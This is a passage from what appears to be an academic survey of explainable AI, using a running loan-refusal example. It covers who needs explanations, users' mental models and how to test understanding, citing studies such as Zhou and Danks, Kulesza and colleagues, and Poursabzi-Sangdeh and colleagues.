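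Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, divide users into three groups and link each to particular goals. Developers and AI researchers want to verify and improve the system. Domain experts, such as physicians or lawyers, want to learn from it. Lay users receive the decisions and want the explanation they are entitled to by law. A single explanation serving all these goals would be overwhelming, so Ribera and Lapedriza propose a separate one for each group.

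The shorter list is easier to use, but it has no obvious place for a regulator or for past borrowers who want to know whether the lender used their records. It also defines one group by what its members know and another by what happens to them. The refused statistician would count as a "lay user" and get a letter written for people with no technical training. The six roles avoid this problem because they describe only a person's relation to the system, but they leave out what the person knows or wants.

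*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes people's knowledge separately from their needs, and rejects both role lists and simple scales of expertise. Knowledge can be formal, instrumental (knowing how to use something) or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject that the data describe, or the wider setting. Ana may have no formal knowledge of credit scoring, but she knows from personal experience whether she missed a payment, while the lender's experts know only what their records show.

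### Two kinds of expertise

*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) recounts a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. Feynman argued that a proper answer depended on the interviewer's background, and that any answer could lead to more questions. With an automated system, the listener's background includes at least two kinds of expertise. Suppose the lender's model used a feature called "utilisation" and the lender published a chart of its effect on the score. A debt adviser would know that utilisation is the share of a credit limit in use, but might not be able to read the chart. A statistician could read the chart without knowing what the label meant.

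In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of knowing about AI. They recruited 96 American undergraduates from an AI course and 83 American online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and general education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain English, one only stated each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, but did not show why one move was better than another.

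Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Both the students and the people without an AI background generally preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they differed over the other two. The students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the numbers higher, and nearly nine times the odds on understandability alone. The people without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the plain statements higher.

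The students still found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements, yet they ranked the robot that gave numbers (NR) as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some people without an AI background were impressed because they couldn't understand the robot. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Technical training did not stop the students from reading too much into an explanation, and may have given them another reason to do so.

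The study measured impressions, so it does not show which group could better predict what a robot would do. Students at a research university also differ from online workers in ways other than their knowledge of AI. Because the task was imaginary, the study could not show what domain knowledge adds.

A more recent experiment suggests that the effect of experience with AI depends on the kind of experience. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and images that explained a model's predictions, with and without an explanatory text by a language model. Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale with the text. The gain was about 0.16 points smaller for each step up a scale of how often people used explanation tools. People who often used AI in everyday life gained more trust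 from the texts than people who rarely used it, but there was no reliable difference in how much better they felt they understood the model.

These comparisons were exploratory. Regular users of explanation tools also gave higher ratings overall, so they had less room to improve. Nearly 60% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for people recruited online, and some may have misunderstood the question.

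The evidence about domain knowledge is less direct. Truss and colleagues chose tasks that needed none. They cite earlier research in which common explanation methods did not reliably improve people's understanding of a model when the task was unfamiliar, and other research in which heat maps helped domain experts find manufacturing defects. Expertise plausibly explains some of the difference, because a heat map shows an inspector where to look on a circuit board but not what the part should look like. But the two results come from different tasks and methods, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

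*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested whether explanations should fit the individual reader, using a system that flagged inappropriate comments. It found that very few of the characteristics it examined affected how people used, understood or trusted the explanations. Ehsan and colleagues had chosen two groups at opposite extremes, which makes differences easier to find. A lender would probably gain more from writing separate letters for applicants and its developers than from adjusting each applicant's letter to their personality.

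### What Ana, the officer and the developer need

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, classify people by their goals. They use "intelligible" broadly, to cover "interpretable" and "explainable" too, and argue that neither intelligibility nor accuracy has value in itself. Both matter only to the extent that they help people reach their goals, so someone who can reach all of hers with a black box has no reason to ask for more. Different goals call for different information, so Zhou and Danks distinguish three groups: Affectees, whose goals the system affects although they don't use it; Users, who work with it to achieve something; and Engineers, who design, build or change it.

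Ana is an Affectee. On this account she can at most change what goes into the system, so she needs to know which changes would affect the result. Another year in her job would, but buying a home would not. She doesn't need to know how the program does the calculation. In the paper's example, someone can know that a system returns *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares both numbers or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. A developer can explain which changes would affect the result without technical language, even for a deep neural network.

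The loan officer is a User, who needs to know what the score is meant to measure and when it can be relied on. Suppose the lender tested its formula only on people with steady salaries. An officer who knew this could set the score aside for a freelance musician whose income doubles one year and halves the next. An officer who knew only that the scores had usually been right could not tell whether the musician was a normal case. This is why Zhou and Danks call trust based only on past performance fragile. The officer needs the design documents, or a readable version of them, and learning the formula by heart wouldn't help. The documents are useful only if the developers tested the system properly and recorded the results.

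The developer, an Engineer, must be able to change the system and so needs to know its internal causal process, including the steps, parameters and training data. The officer may notice that the lender has refused applicants who should have passed, but only someone who can follow the program can find the line of code that drops fractions of an income. Engineers need the most demanding kind of intelligibility, and Zhou and Danks wrote in 2020 that deep networks almost never had it.

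It is also the only kind that requires confidential details, so they think a company can keep its secrets and still give Affectees and Users what they need. That is less true of small models. Anyone who learned the exact scores of four suitably different applicants could calculate the weights in the lender's formula.

The account of Ana's needs is too narrow, because she can also contest the decision, and to do so she may need to know how the lender chose its weights. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, makes a related point by distinguishing what a person wants explained from the information used to explain it. Ana may not be interested in the training procedure itself, but information about it may still be part of the best explanation of why she was refused.

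Zhou and Danks could keep their classification consistent by answering that anyone who wants to understand the system's inner workings counts as an Engineer, whatever their job. But Ana would then be an Engineer who can't change the system, and a lender that followed the scheme would probably never think to send her an Engineer's explanation.

### Whether intelligibility must cost accuracy

Zhou and Danks use the same account to reply to a common argument against intelligible systems. The intelligible models that a lender could use are a subset of all the models available to it, so the best intelligible model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. Since this subset is usually much smaller than the full set, the most accurate model will probably lie outside it. According to the argument, a lender under pressure to improve its predictions should therefore treat intelligibility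 as desirable but not essential.

Zhou and Danks reply that this assumes accuracy is the only goal anyone could have. The comparison between *I* and *M* may be correct, but it can't show that a small gain in accuracy is worth more to Ana than being able to find a false record.

Their account suggests another reply, that *I* differs from person to person. If Ana needs to know only which inputs matter, *I* may include nearly every model in *M*, and she can have what she needs without losing accuracy. For the developer, *I* may be small, and the lender may have to choose between a more accurate network and a model whose faults someone can trace. Even then, the loss of accuracy may be slight. Räz cites results suggesting that interpretable models can perform about as well as black boxes on data in tables, such as a lender's records, and concludes that people should prefer interpretable models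 where this holds.

### What people ask of explanations for different uses

Zhou and Danks worked out what people need by argument, whereas Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people directly in two surveys, reported in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. In the first, 35 experts in explainable AI each considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. They imagined using explanations for up to six purposes and, for each purpose, rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5. In the second, 32 online workers who owned financial assets considered the investment application, after training in what the criteria meant.

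The table gives the two groups' combined average ratings for decision support, where someone uses the system's advice to make a decision, and for auditing, where someone checks, for example, whether the system complies with the law. Ranks are in brackets.

| Criterion | What the explanation should do | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Reflect how confident the system is | 4.31 (1) | 4.06 (4) |
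| Translucence | Make its own limits clear | 4.24 (2) | 4.36 (2) |
| Faithfulness | Be true of how the system works | 4.22 (3) | 4.66 (1) |
| Comprehensibility | Be easy to understand | 4.07 (4) | 3.60 (7) |
| Interactivity | Answer follow-up questions | 4.06 (5) | 3.93 (6) |
| Actionability | Help the person decide what to do next | 3.97 (6) | 3.34 (8) |
| Stability | Stay consistent across similar cases | 3.88 (7) | 3.97 (5) |
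| Personalisation | Suit the person's needs and preferences | 3.58 (8) | 2.87 (10) |
| Coherence | Agree with what the person already knows | 3.43 (9) | 3.27 (9) |
| Completeness | Cover everything the system uses, or apply to many cases | 3.34 (10) | 4.28 (3) |
| Novelty | Offer new information | 3.18 (11) | 2.73 (12) |
| Compactness | Give only what is necessary | 3.09 (12) | 2.84 (11) |

Completeness changes most, from tenth place for decision support to third for auditing. An officer deciding on one applicant doesn't need an account of the whole model, but an auditor who sees only part of it may miss an unlawful feature. Ease of understanding matters less to auditors, perhaps because they expect to spend time on the work. Faithfulness and a clear statement of the explanation's limits are among the top three for both uses. The order of the top three for decision support means little, since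 they are only 0.09 points apart.

The experts and the workers sometimes disagreed. For decision support, the experts put interactivity first, at 4.29, while the workers gave it 3.81. For finding out what a system can do, the workers rated personalisation at 4.28, while the experts gave it 3.63. Liao and colleagues suspect that ordinary users would rather have a suitable explanation straight away than ask for it in stages.

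The experts' priorities varied with the purpose but not detectably with the application. The survey had about seven experts for each application, so it could easily have missed such differences. It also recorded what people thought they would want, which may not be what would help them. Liao and colleagues set aside contesting a decision as a later step, so the ratings are a better guide to what the officer or a regulator wants than to what Ana wants.

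### Whether an explanation can be objectively good

If the same letter can be a good explanation for an auditor and a bad one for Ana, calling it good might seem to describe only how somebody reacts to it. Räz accepts that explanations depend to some extent on the audience and its purpose, but worries about a radical version of this view, in which the person who asks for an explanation also decides what counts as an acceptable answer. The quality of an explanation could then vary with "the mood of the person asking for it", and the statement about renting would be a good explanation if it satisfied Ana.

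Räz argues against the radical version using counterfactual explanations, which identify inputs close to a person's own that would have changed the decision. People may disagree about what "close" means, but any correct answer depends on where the model's decisions change. With one missed payment and two years in her job, Ana passes if her income is at least 33,334. A letter from the lender telling her that 33,000 is enough would be wrong, even if she were pleased with it.

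Once we have specified the reader and their goal, it is also a factual question whether a true answer helps them. For example, we could give Ana a letter that contains a false record and see whether she finds it.

This reply seems right, but a lot depends on how we specify the person and the goal. Ana might find the error in an hour with an adviser's help but not in five minutes alone. A lender that sends the same letter to thousands of people also can't judge it by what one person can understand. Räz notes that in science, whether people can grasp an explanation is a matter for the scientific community, whose members share a training. Loan applicants don't, so a regulator would have to choose a standard, such as that nine in ten refused applicants can use the letter to find a false record. The regulator could test whether a letter meets this standard, but couldn't determine from facts alone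 whether nine in ten is enough.

A harder problem is that a false explanation can sometimes help someone reach a goal. Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "Every applicant needs three years in their job." This is false, because someone with no missed payments and an income of 30,000 passes with no time in their job at all. Yet if Ana believes it and waits a year, she gets her loan. Zhou and Danks accept this consequence. They recommend truth as the default, but they ultimately care about whether the information helps people succeed. Their main example is simplifications that leave out irrelevant details.

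Räz is stricter, and holds that people must be able to grasp an explanation and that it must be sufficiently grounded in facts. Ana would need to know where a simplification is wrong, but a full list of its faults could overload her. Räz therefore considers having an expert guide each person through the differences that matter for their goals, which would work better than a standard letter but cost much more.

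Getting the loan is not enough to make the explanation intelligible in the working sense. Once her income rose to 34,000, she would keep waiting because of the false rule, even though she could already be approved. This is also why it is risky to judge an explanation against a single goal at a single time.

### Several roles and conflicting goals

One person can have several goals. The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on a score, and may then have to explain the refusal to Ana, for which he or she needs to know what would have changed it. A developer who applies for a loan from her own employer is both an Engineer and an Affectee. Zhou and Danks doubt that this causes much trouble in practice, because Engineers' information includes most of what the other groups need, and people tend to switch quickly between goals instead of pursuing them all at once.

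That is plausible for the developer, who can look up whatever she needs. It is less reassuring for the officer, who may not have time to use the extra information. The officer needs a short explanation when there is a queue of applicants, and a much more complete one when Ana complains. The lender could provide both, but it would have to notice that the same officer needs both.

Conflicts between the person explaining and the explainee are more serious. Ribera and Lapedriza note that the two may have different goals, and that whoever explains a system to domain experts wants them to adopt it. A company that sells a scoring system to Ana's lender wants the officers to use the scores, but the officers need to know when not to use them.

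An explanation can serve the first of these goals without serving the second. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared several ways of explaining a predictive policing system. People's ratings of their own trust averaged 60.98 with hybrid explanations and 41.23 with the other types, but there were no major differences in appropriate trust, which means trusting a system only as far as it deserves. A vendor could count the higher ratings as a success, but one comment from the study was that explanations "will not help in trusting fundamentally biased system". Someone who doubts that the police should use such a system at all needs evidence about its effects, which a clearer account of each prediction would not provide.

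The explainer also chooses which question to answer. A letter about what Ana should change takes the lender's model for granted, and Räz points out that it may be more appropriate to ask whether the lender should use a different model. Even if the letter is true and clear, Ana might never think to ask whether the model should change.

A dishonest explainer could also exploit people's backgrounds. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) notes that the researchers in the three-robot experiment displayed the numbers in good faith. Someone who knew that people tend to trust numbers could add manipulated ones to make a system seem more reliable than it is.

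Explainees can have bad goals too. An applicant who plans to borrow without repaying would find the formula very useful for deciding which figures to falsify. On Zhou and Danks's account, the formula would be highly intelligible to that applicant, but the lender would still have good reason not to help.

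## How the user's mental model enters the judgement

Two applicants with the same role, background and goal can learn different things from the same letter, because each already has their own idea of how the lender decides. That idea is a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) describes mental models as subjective interpretations that people build from earlier experience and assumptions.

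Suppose Ana believes only income counts. A colleague who earns 28,000 got a loan, so she thinks 28,000 is enough and expected to pass with her own income of 30,000. In fact the colleague, who has only just started their job, passed with 8.4 points because of a clean payment record.

### From beliefs to predictions

*How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) treats a mental model as a set of connected pieces of knowledge that a person can run in her head. Ana predicts a result by comparing an applicant's income with 28,000. She predicts approval for someone who earns 40,000, has missed two payments and is new in the job, but the lender's system gives that person 12 − 8 + 0 = 4 points and refuses the loan.

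Schrills and Franke list three ways in which a mental model can be wrong. It can leave out a relevant element, as Ana's leaves out missed payments and years in the job. It can include an irrelevant element, as it would if she thought the lender counted renting. Or it can connect the right elements wrongly, as it would if she knew that missed payments count but thought each one took off only one point.

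Counting her correct predictions would not show which of these errors she has made. She would predict approval for the applicant with two missed payments whether she ignored those payments or thought they took off only two points in total. In the first case she needs to learn that missed payments count, and in the second that they count for more than she thinks.

### What different letters do to Ana's belief

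The table shows what Ana might conclude from three letters, all of them true.

| What the lender sends Ana | What she may conclude | Effect on her belief that only income counts |
|---|---|---|
| The formula with her values | Missed payments and years in the job count too | Corrects it |
| "With an income of 34,000 you would have been approved" | The lender has raised its income limit to 34,000 | Leaves it standing |
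| "Without the missed payment you would have been approved" | The lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment | Corrects part of it but adds a new error |

The letter about income should puzzle Ana, since her colleague passed with 28,000, but she can keep her belief by changing one number in it. People do this with real systems. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Tullio and colleagues of a program that predicted whether office workers were available. When its users met evidence against their mental model, they often tried to make it fit. Another applicant might believe that lenders look only at payment records. The same letter that confirms Ana's mistake would teach this applicant that income matters.

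The letter about the missed payment leads Ana to infer that the missed payment alone ruled her out. The lender never wrote this, and it is false, because with three years in her job she would have passed despite the missed payment. To reduce this kind of misunderstanding, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for the other, in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. The lender could add, "Even with the missed payment, one more year in your job would have been enough."

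### Explanations that are true but cover little

The letter about income is true, but it leaves out most of how the lender decides. Kulesza and colleagues studied truthfulness and coverage separately, calling them soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, so it is close to faithfulness. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes.

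Researchers built a program that recommended music in two steps. It searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched a participant's, and picked 20 artists those listeners played. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by these artists, based on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs each. They had explanations on paper, and after every song a researcher asked them why they thought the program had chosen it.

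Kulesza and colleagues made some explanations less sound by describing a single tree that imitated the 100 real ones, or an even simpler tree that used only one feature. They made some less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out an overview of the whole process. They scored each participant's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

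| Soundness and completeness | Account of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the process | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Some of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Both medium | One imitation tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High soundness, low completeness | Some of the 100 real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst |
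| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-best average |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Accuracy did have a drawback, since people who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times for the others. An account of the whole process seems to have helped people given the real trees make sense of the detail. Low soundness had a different drawback, because the three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen the tree with one feature. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation.

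Nobody's mental model was perfect, and the best score was 8.4. Every participant at some point thought the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of the features it used. Ana could make the same mistake about the lender's formula, for example by assuming that the lender also looks at her savings.

Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusually attentive participants could have produced the pattern. The scoring also favoured people who said a lot, and only two of the groups had an overview of the process to repeat. The study is therefore weak evidence that completeness matters more than soundness in general, but better evidence that a designer can't assume a short, true explanation will leave people with a good model.

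### The smallest correction that makes sense of a decision

If the lender knew what Ana believed, it could correct her mistakes without explaining everything. Researchers have made this idea precise in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that planning programs usually justified a plan in terms of their own model of the task, a practice they called a "soliloquy". They proposed that the program instead correct the person's model until the plan makes sense in it.

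One example is Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, which also lowers its torso, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of toppling expects only three actions and thinks tucking in the arm wastes time.

Let *R* be the robot's model and *H* the person's model of the robot. *C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of a plan *π* according to a model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works according to *M*. The robot's plan *π* is the best one in its own model, so *C*(*π*, *R*) = *C*\*(*R*). It needs explaining if

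*C*(*π*, *H*) > *C*\*(*H*)

which is true for Fetch because 4 > 3 if every action costs 1. A complete explanation is a set of corrections *E*, all of them true of *R*, that makes the plan the best one in the corrected model:

*C*(*π*, *H* + *E*) = *C*\*(*H* + *E*)

Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest such set. For Fetch it has one member, "moving requires a tucked arm".

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso. She doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, so she now expects a separate action for the torso, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a kind of explanation that no further true correction can undo. For Fetch, this means telling her both that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

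They tested the method on three standard types of planning problem, and simulated the person's model by randomly deleting parts of the program's. In two types, one to three of the ten possible corrections were enough. In the third, it took four or all five of the possible corrections. No people took part, so the test shows how short the explanations can be but not whether anyone finds them helpful.

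The same method works on Ana. In the lender's points, her model is

score = 3 × income in tens of thousands

with 8 points needed to pass, so she expects to pass with 9. One true correction, that each missed payment costs four points, brings her down to 5 and makes sense of the refusal. It would still make sense if she later learned about years in the job, since her score would then be 7. But until she learns about them, she will calculate that she needs an income of 40,000, when 33,334 would be enough. The smallest correction that makes sense of a decision may not be enough for someone who has to act on it.

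A false correction could also make the refusal understandable to Ana. If she believed that tenants lose two points, she would expect to score 7. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude such explanations by requiring every correction to be true of the program's model. They note that without this requirement the program could deceive people.

The method also assumes that the program has access to the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the program can. Even then, several explanations may be equally small. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence that people value some of them more than others, although they are equivalent in theory.

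### Drawing out a mental model and scoring it

The lender has no direct access to Ana's beliefs, so it would have to infer them from what she says or does. Researchers use several methods:

- **Free description.** Ana describes how she thinks the lender decides, in an interview or while thinking aloud. Researchers sort her statements into correct and incorrect ones. Kulesza and colleagues had two people do this independently for 12% of their data, and they agreed on 83% of the labels. If Ana doesn't mention missed payments, though, she may know about them and not have thought to say so.
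- **Drawing.** Ana draws the things that count and connects them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes how teachers compare students' diagrams with experts' in this way. Schrills and Franke point out that a plain list can reveal missing and irrelevant elements, but that the drawing needs arrows to reveal every wrong connection.
- **Prediction.** Ana predicts what the system will do with new applicants, or when it will make a mistake. This is easy to score but doesn't locate the error in her model.
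- **Teaching back.** Ana explains the system to someone who plays a newcomer. The newcomer's questions can expose gaps that she would skip in a description, but the researcher has to judge how good her answers are.

Schrills and Franke propose a method that is easier to score. Researchers build a mock system with rules they have chosen, such as a program that diagnoses diabetes, and show participants some of its decisions. The participants then reconstruct the rules by choosing conditions from a list and stating whether each combination makes the diagnosis more or less likely. The researchers count the correct, missing and wrongly connected elements. The method requires a system with known rules, so it would suit the lender's formula but not a large neural network.

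### How a questionnaire can overstate knowledge

In September 2026, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, described how they built a questionnaire for FairAware, a tool that helps people without technical training check whether a system recommends jobs fairly. They tested it on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. They found no validated questionnaire for mental models of fairness measures, so they wrote nine questions of three types:

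| Type | What the person has to do | Share of the marks | A similar question for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Remember what a term means | 16% | What does the lender count as a missed payment? |
| Simulation | Work out what the system would do | 36% | What happens to the score after a second missed payment? |
| Articulation | Explain something in her own words | 48% | Why did your colleague pass with a lower income? |

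Questions that involved the tool's central idea, an overall fairness score that combines four measures, were worth 72% of the marks. Verheyden and colleagues used a pilot to avoid questions that were too easy or too hard. For the open questions, they listed the points that earned marks. Two researchers scored the same tenth of the answers to check how well they agreed, and then one of them scored the rest.

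Two questions tested whether participants understood the impact ratio, which is the rate at which one group gets a recommendation divided by the rate for the most privileged group. Before using the tool, 40 of the 70 participants chose the right meaning from a list. When the next question asked them to explain the term in their own words, 16 of those 40 scored zero, even though they could still see the list. Some had probably guessed, and others could recognise a correct answer but not produce one.

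Open questions can go wrong too. Of the 30 people who had not chosen the right meaning, 11 got full marks for their own explanation. Some people who know an answer may also not bother to write it out. The option "I don't know" did not solve the problem, because only one of the four people who wrote that they did not know what the term meant had chosen it in the list. The lender would learn more by asking Ana in both ways than by relying on either alone.

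Verheyden and colleagues also found that participants' questionnaire scores did not predict who could use the tool to identify the group that the system treated worst. Forty-two participants named it correctly, but the tool displayed the worst-treated groups prominently, so people could find one without understanding the measures.

### Explanations designed from people's own reasoning

Researchers can also use mental models to decide what an explanation should contain. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues did this for a system that detects fake product reviews. They interviewed ten university graduates and had them think aloud as they judged real and fake reviews. The participants tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. Contradictions, very long descriptions and repeated urging to buy made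 them suspicious.

Naveed and colleagues wrote these signs into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified the reviews and explained the results. For each sign, it had to describe what it had detected, how a person would perceive it and why it mattered. Then 166 other people compared its explanations for six reviews with those from an older method, which highlights the words that most influenced a classifier. Ratings ran from −2 (strong preference for highlighting) to +2 (strong preference for the written explanations).

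| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

People clearly preferred the written explanations, but the six ratings are not independent evidence of this. The ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so participants barely distinguished between them. The study also can't show whether the interview findings led to this preference or people simply prefer sentences to coloured words, because Naveed and colleagues did not include written explanations produced without those findings.

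A more serious problem is that the instructions reproduced people's reasoning about reviews and did not aim to reproduce the classifier's. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and acknowledge that persuasive explanations with little substance could mislead. If the lender based its letters on the reasoning of applicants like Ana, it would write about income and confirm her mistake. It would be safer for the lender to use her mental model to choose familiar words and decide which errors to correct, but to take the reasons from its own system. Naveed and colleagues come close to this approach when they propose judging an explanation by how well it fits both the system and evidence that people can assess.

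### Whether asking changes the model

One objection to all of these methods is that asking questions can change a person's mental model or even create one. Ana may never have wondered how the lender decides until a researcher asks her. If the researcher then asks how much a missed payment matters, she learns that missed payments probably matter.

Some studies show signs that taking part changed participants' mental models. One of Kulesza and colleagues' participants asked whether the program took song lyrics into account. The researcher refused to answer, so the participant reread the list of features and concluded, "Oh right, so probably not then." Someone listening at home would have had less reason to check. Naveed and colleagues interviewed someone who reported changing their mind after seeing how the system had classified some reviews: "I used to believe fake reviews are long and polished".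 Mueller and colleagues warn that experiments tacitly make participants explain the system to themselves. This can teach them something, because people often learn more from producing an explanation than from receiving one.

Verheyden and colleagues gave people the same questionnaire before and after they used FairAware, and the median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. No comparison group answered it twice without using the tool, so some of this small gain may have come from having seen the questions before.

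Researchers can reduce these effects but not remove them. They can ask Ana to choose between two job offers before they ask how the lender decides, and ask broad questions before specific ones. They can avoid telling her whether her predictions were right, and use new questions of equal difficulty in the second test. If one group takes both tests without an explanation, its improvement shows how much people can learn from the questions alone. Another group can take a test only after the explanation, so that no earlier test has prepared it. To find out whether Ana made up her answer on the spot, the researchers can ask her again a week later in different words.

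To choose between two letters, the lender may not need to know exactly what Ana believed before anyone asked her. It can give each letter to a different group of applicants and ask both groups the same questions. But the questions may help one group more than the other. If they prompt people with the vaguer letter to reread it more carefully, the two letters will seem closer in quality than they are for applicants who read them at home.

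## Testing understanding by what people can do

When the lender tests its letters on groups of applicants, what it learns depends on what the questions require people to do. Researchers mainly use five tasks, and the table shows how each applies to the lender's system.

| Task | A question about the lender's system | A way to succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output (forward simulation) | Someone earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has been in the job for a year. Does the lender approve? (Yes, with 9 points.) | Recall a similar applicant |
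| Predict the effect of a change (counterfactual simulation) | Would Ana pass if she had never missed a payment but had just started her job? (Yes, with 9 points.) | Guess from general knowledge of lending |
| Find an input that gives a wanted output | What income does someone with two missed payments and five years in the job need? (About 36,667.) | Name a very high income |
| Spot an error | The system gives 8 points to someone with an income of 30,000, no missed payments and three years in the job. Is that correct? (No, it should be 12.) | Distrust every result |
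| Decide with the system's help | Will this applicant repay the loan? | Accept whatever the system recommends |

The two prediction tasks test interpretability most directly, because people have to work out what the model does. Finding an input is closer to what Ana needs if she wants a loan, but it is harder to score because many answers are correct. An applicant who answers "earn 100,000" would be right but wouldn't show much knowledge of the system, so a researcher should also check how close the answer is to the lowest income that works.

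The error in the table departs from the lender's rule, so anyone who knows the rule can find it. A system can also follow its rule and still misjudge a case, such as the freelance musician with an unsteady income. An officer has to know something about musicians as well as about the system to notice that kind of error.

A score means little without a comparison. If the lender would approve 70 of the 100 applicants in a test, someone who always answers "approved" gets 70% right. Researchers can use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or compare people who had an explanation with people who had none. They also have to decide whether people can look at the explanation during the test, because that determines whether the test measures how well people use the explanation or what they learned from it.

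### Why and why not

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami reported two experiments in which a total of 211 people learned how a small decision tree worked. Participants saw examples of its inputs and outputs, and most also received one type of explanation. They then answered questions about the tree without access to any explanation.

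In the first experiment, the tree used measurements such as heart rate to predict whether someone was exercising. Participants already knew how exercise affects the body, so they could answer some questions correctly without learning anything about the tree, and could get others wrong because the tree did not work as they expected. Either effect makes it hard to tell how much the explanations contributed. The second experiment therefore used abstract labels that gave participants no such clues.

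In that experiment, people who had seen answers to "why" questions were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 74.2% for "why not" and 61.7% for people without explanations. Answers to "what if" questions did not help, perhaps because they only show what the system does with another input, which gives people one more example but no rule.

The difference between "why" and "why not" is surprising, because the two are logically equivalent when a system has only two outputs. Whatever explains a refusal also explains why there was no approval. But people have to do more work to turn a "why not" answer into a rule. Suppose a different lender refuses people who earn less than 30,000 and have also missed a payment, and approves everyone else. It could explain a refusal in two ways:

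- "We refused you because you earn less than 30,000 and have missed a payment."
- "We did not approve you because you do not earn 30,000 or more and do not have a clean payment record."

Both are true, but someone who reads only the "why not" version could easily conclude that approval requires a good income and a clean record, when either is enough. They would then wrongly predict a refusal for someone who earns 50,000 and has missed a payment.

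The experiment is good evidence that the wording of an explanation affects what people learn from it. It is weaker evidence about larger systems, because a complete "why" answer for a small tree fits into one sentence.

### Estimating apartment prices with a model

A loan officer benefits from being able to predict a system only if it leads to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who infer interpretability from what users do, tested whether being able to predict a system improves decisions in four experiments with about 3,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose them to fit the results. Their paper first appeared in 2018, and the version with all four experiments appeared in 2021.

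Members of the public estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so any difference in behaviour should have come from how the researchers presented the models.

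In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used three measures across the experiments, where *m* is the model's prediction:

- Simulation error is |*m* − *u*ₘ|, where *u*ₘ is the person's guess at the model's prediction. If someone guesses $900,000 and the model predicts $1,100,000, the error is $200,000.
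- Deviation is |*m* − *u*ₐ|, where *u*ₐ is the person's own estimate of the price. If the same person then estimates $1,000,000, the deviation is $100,000.
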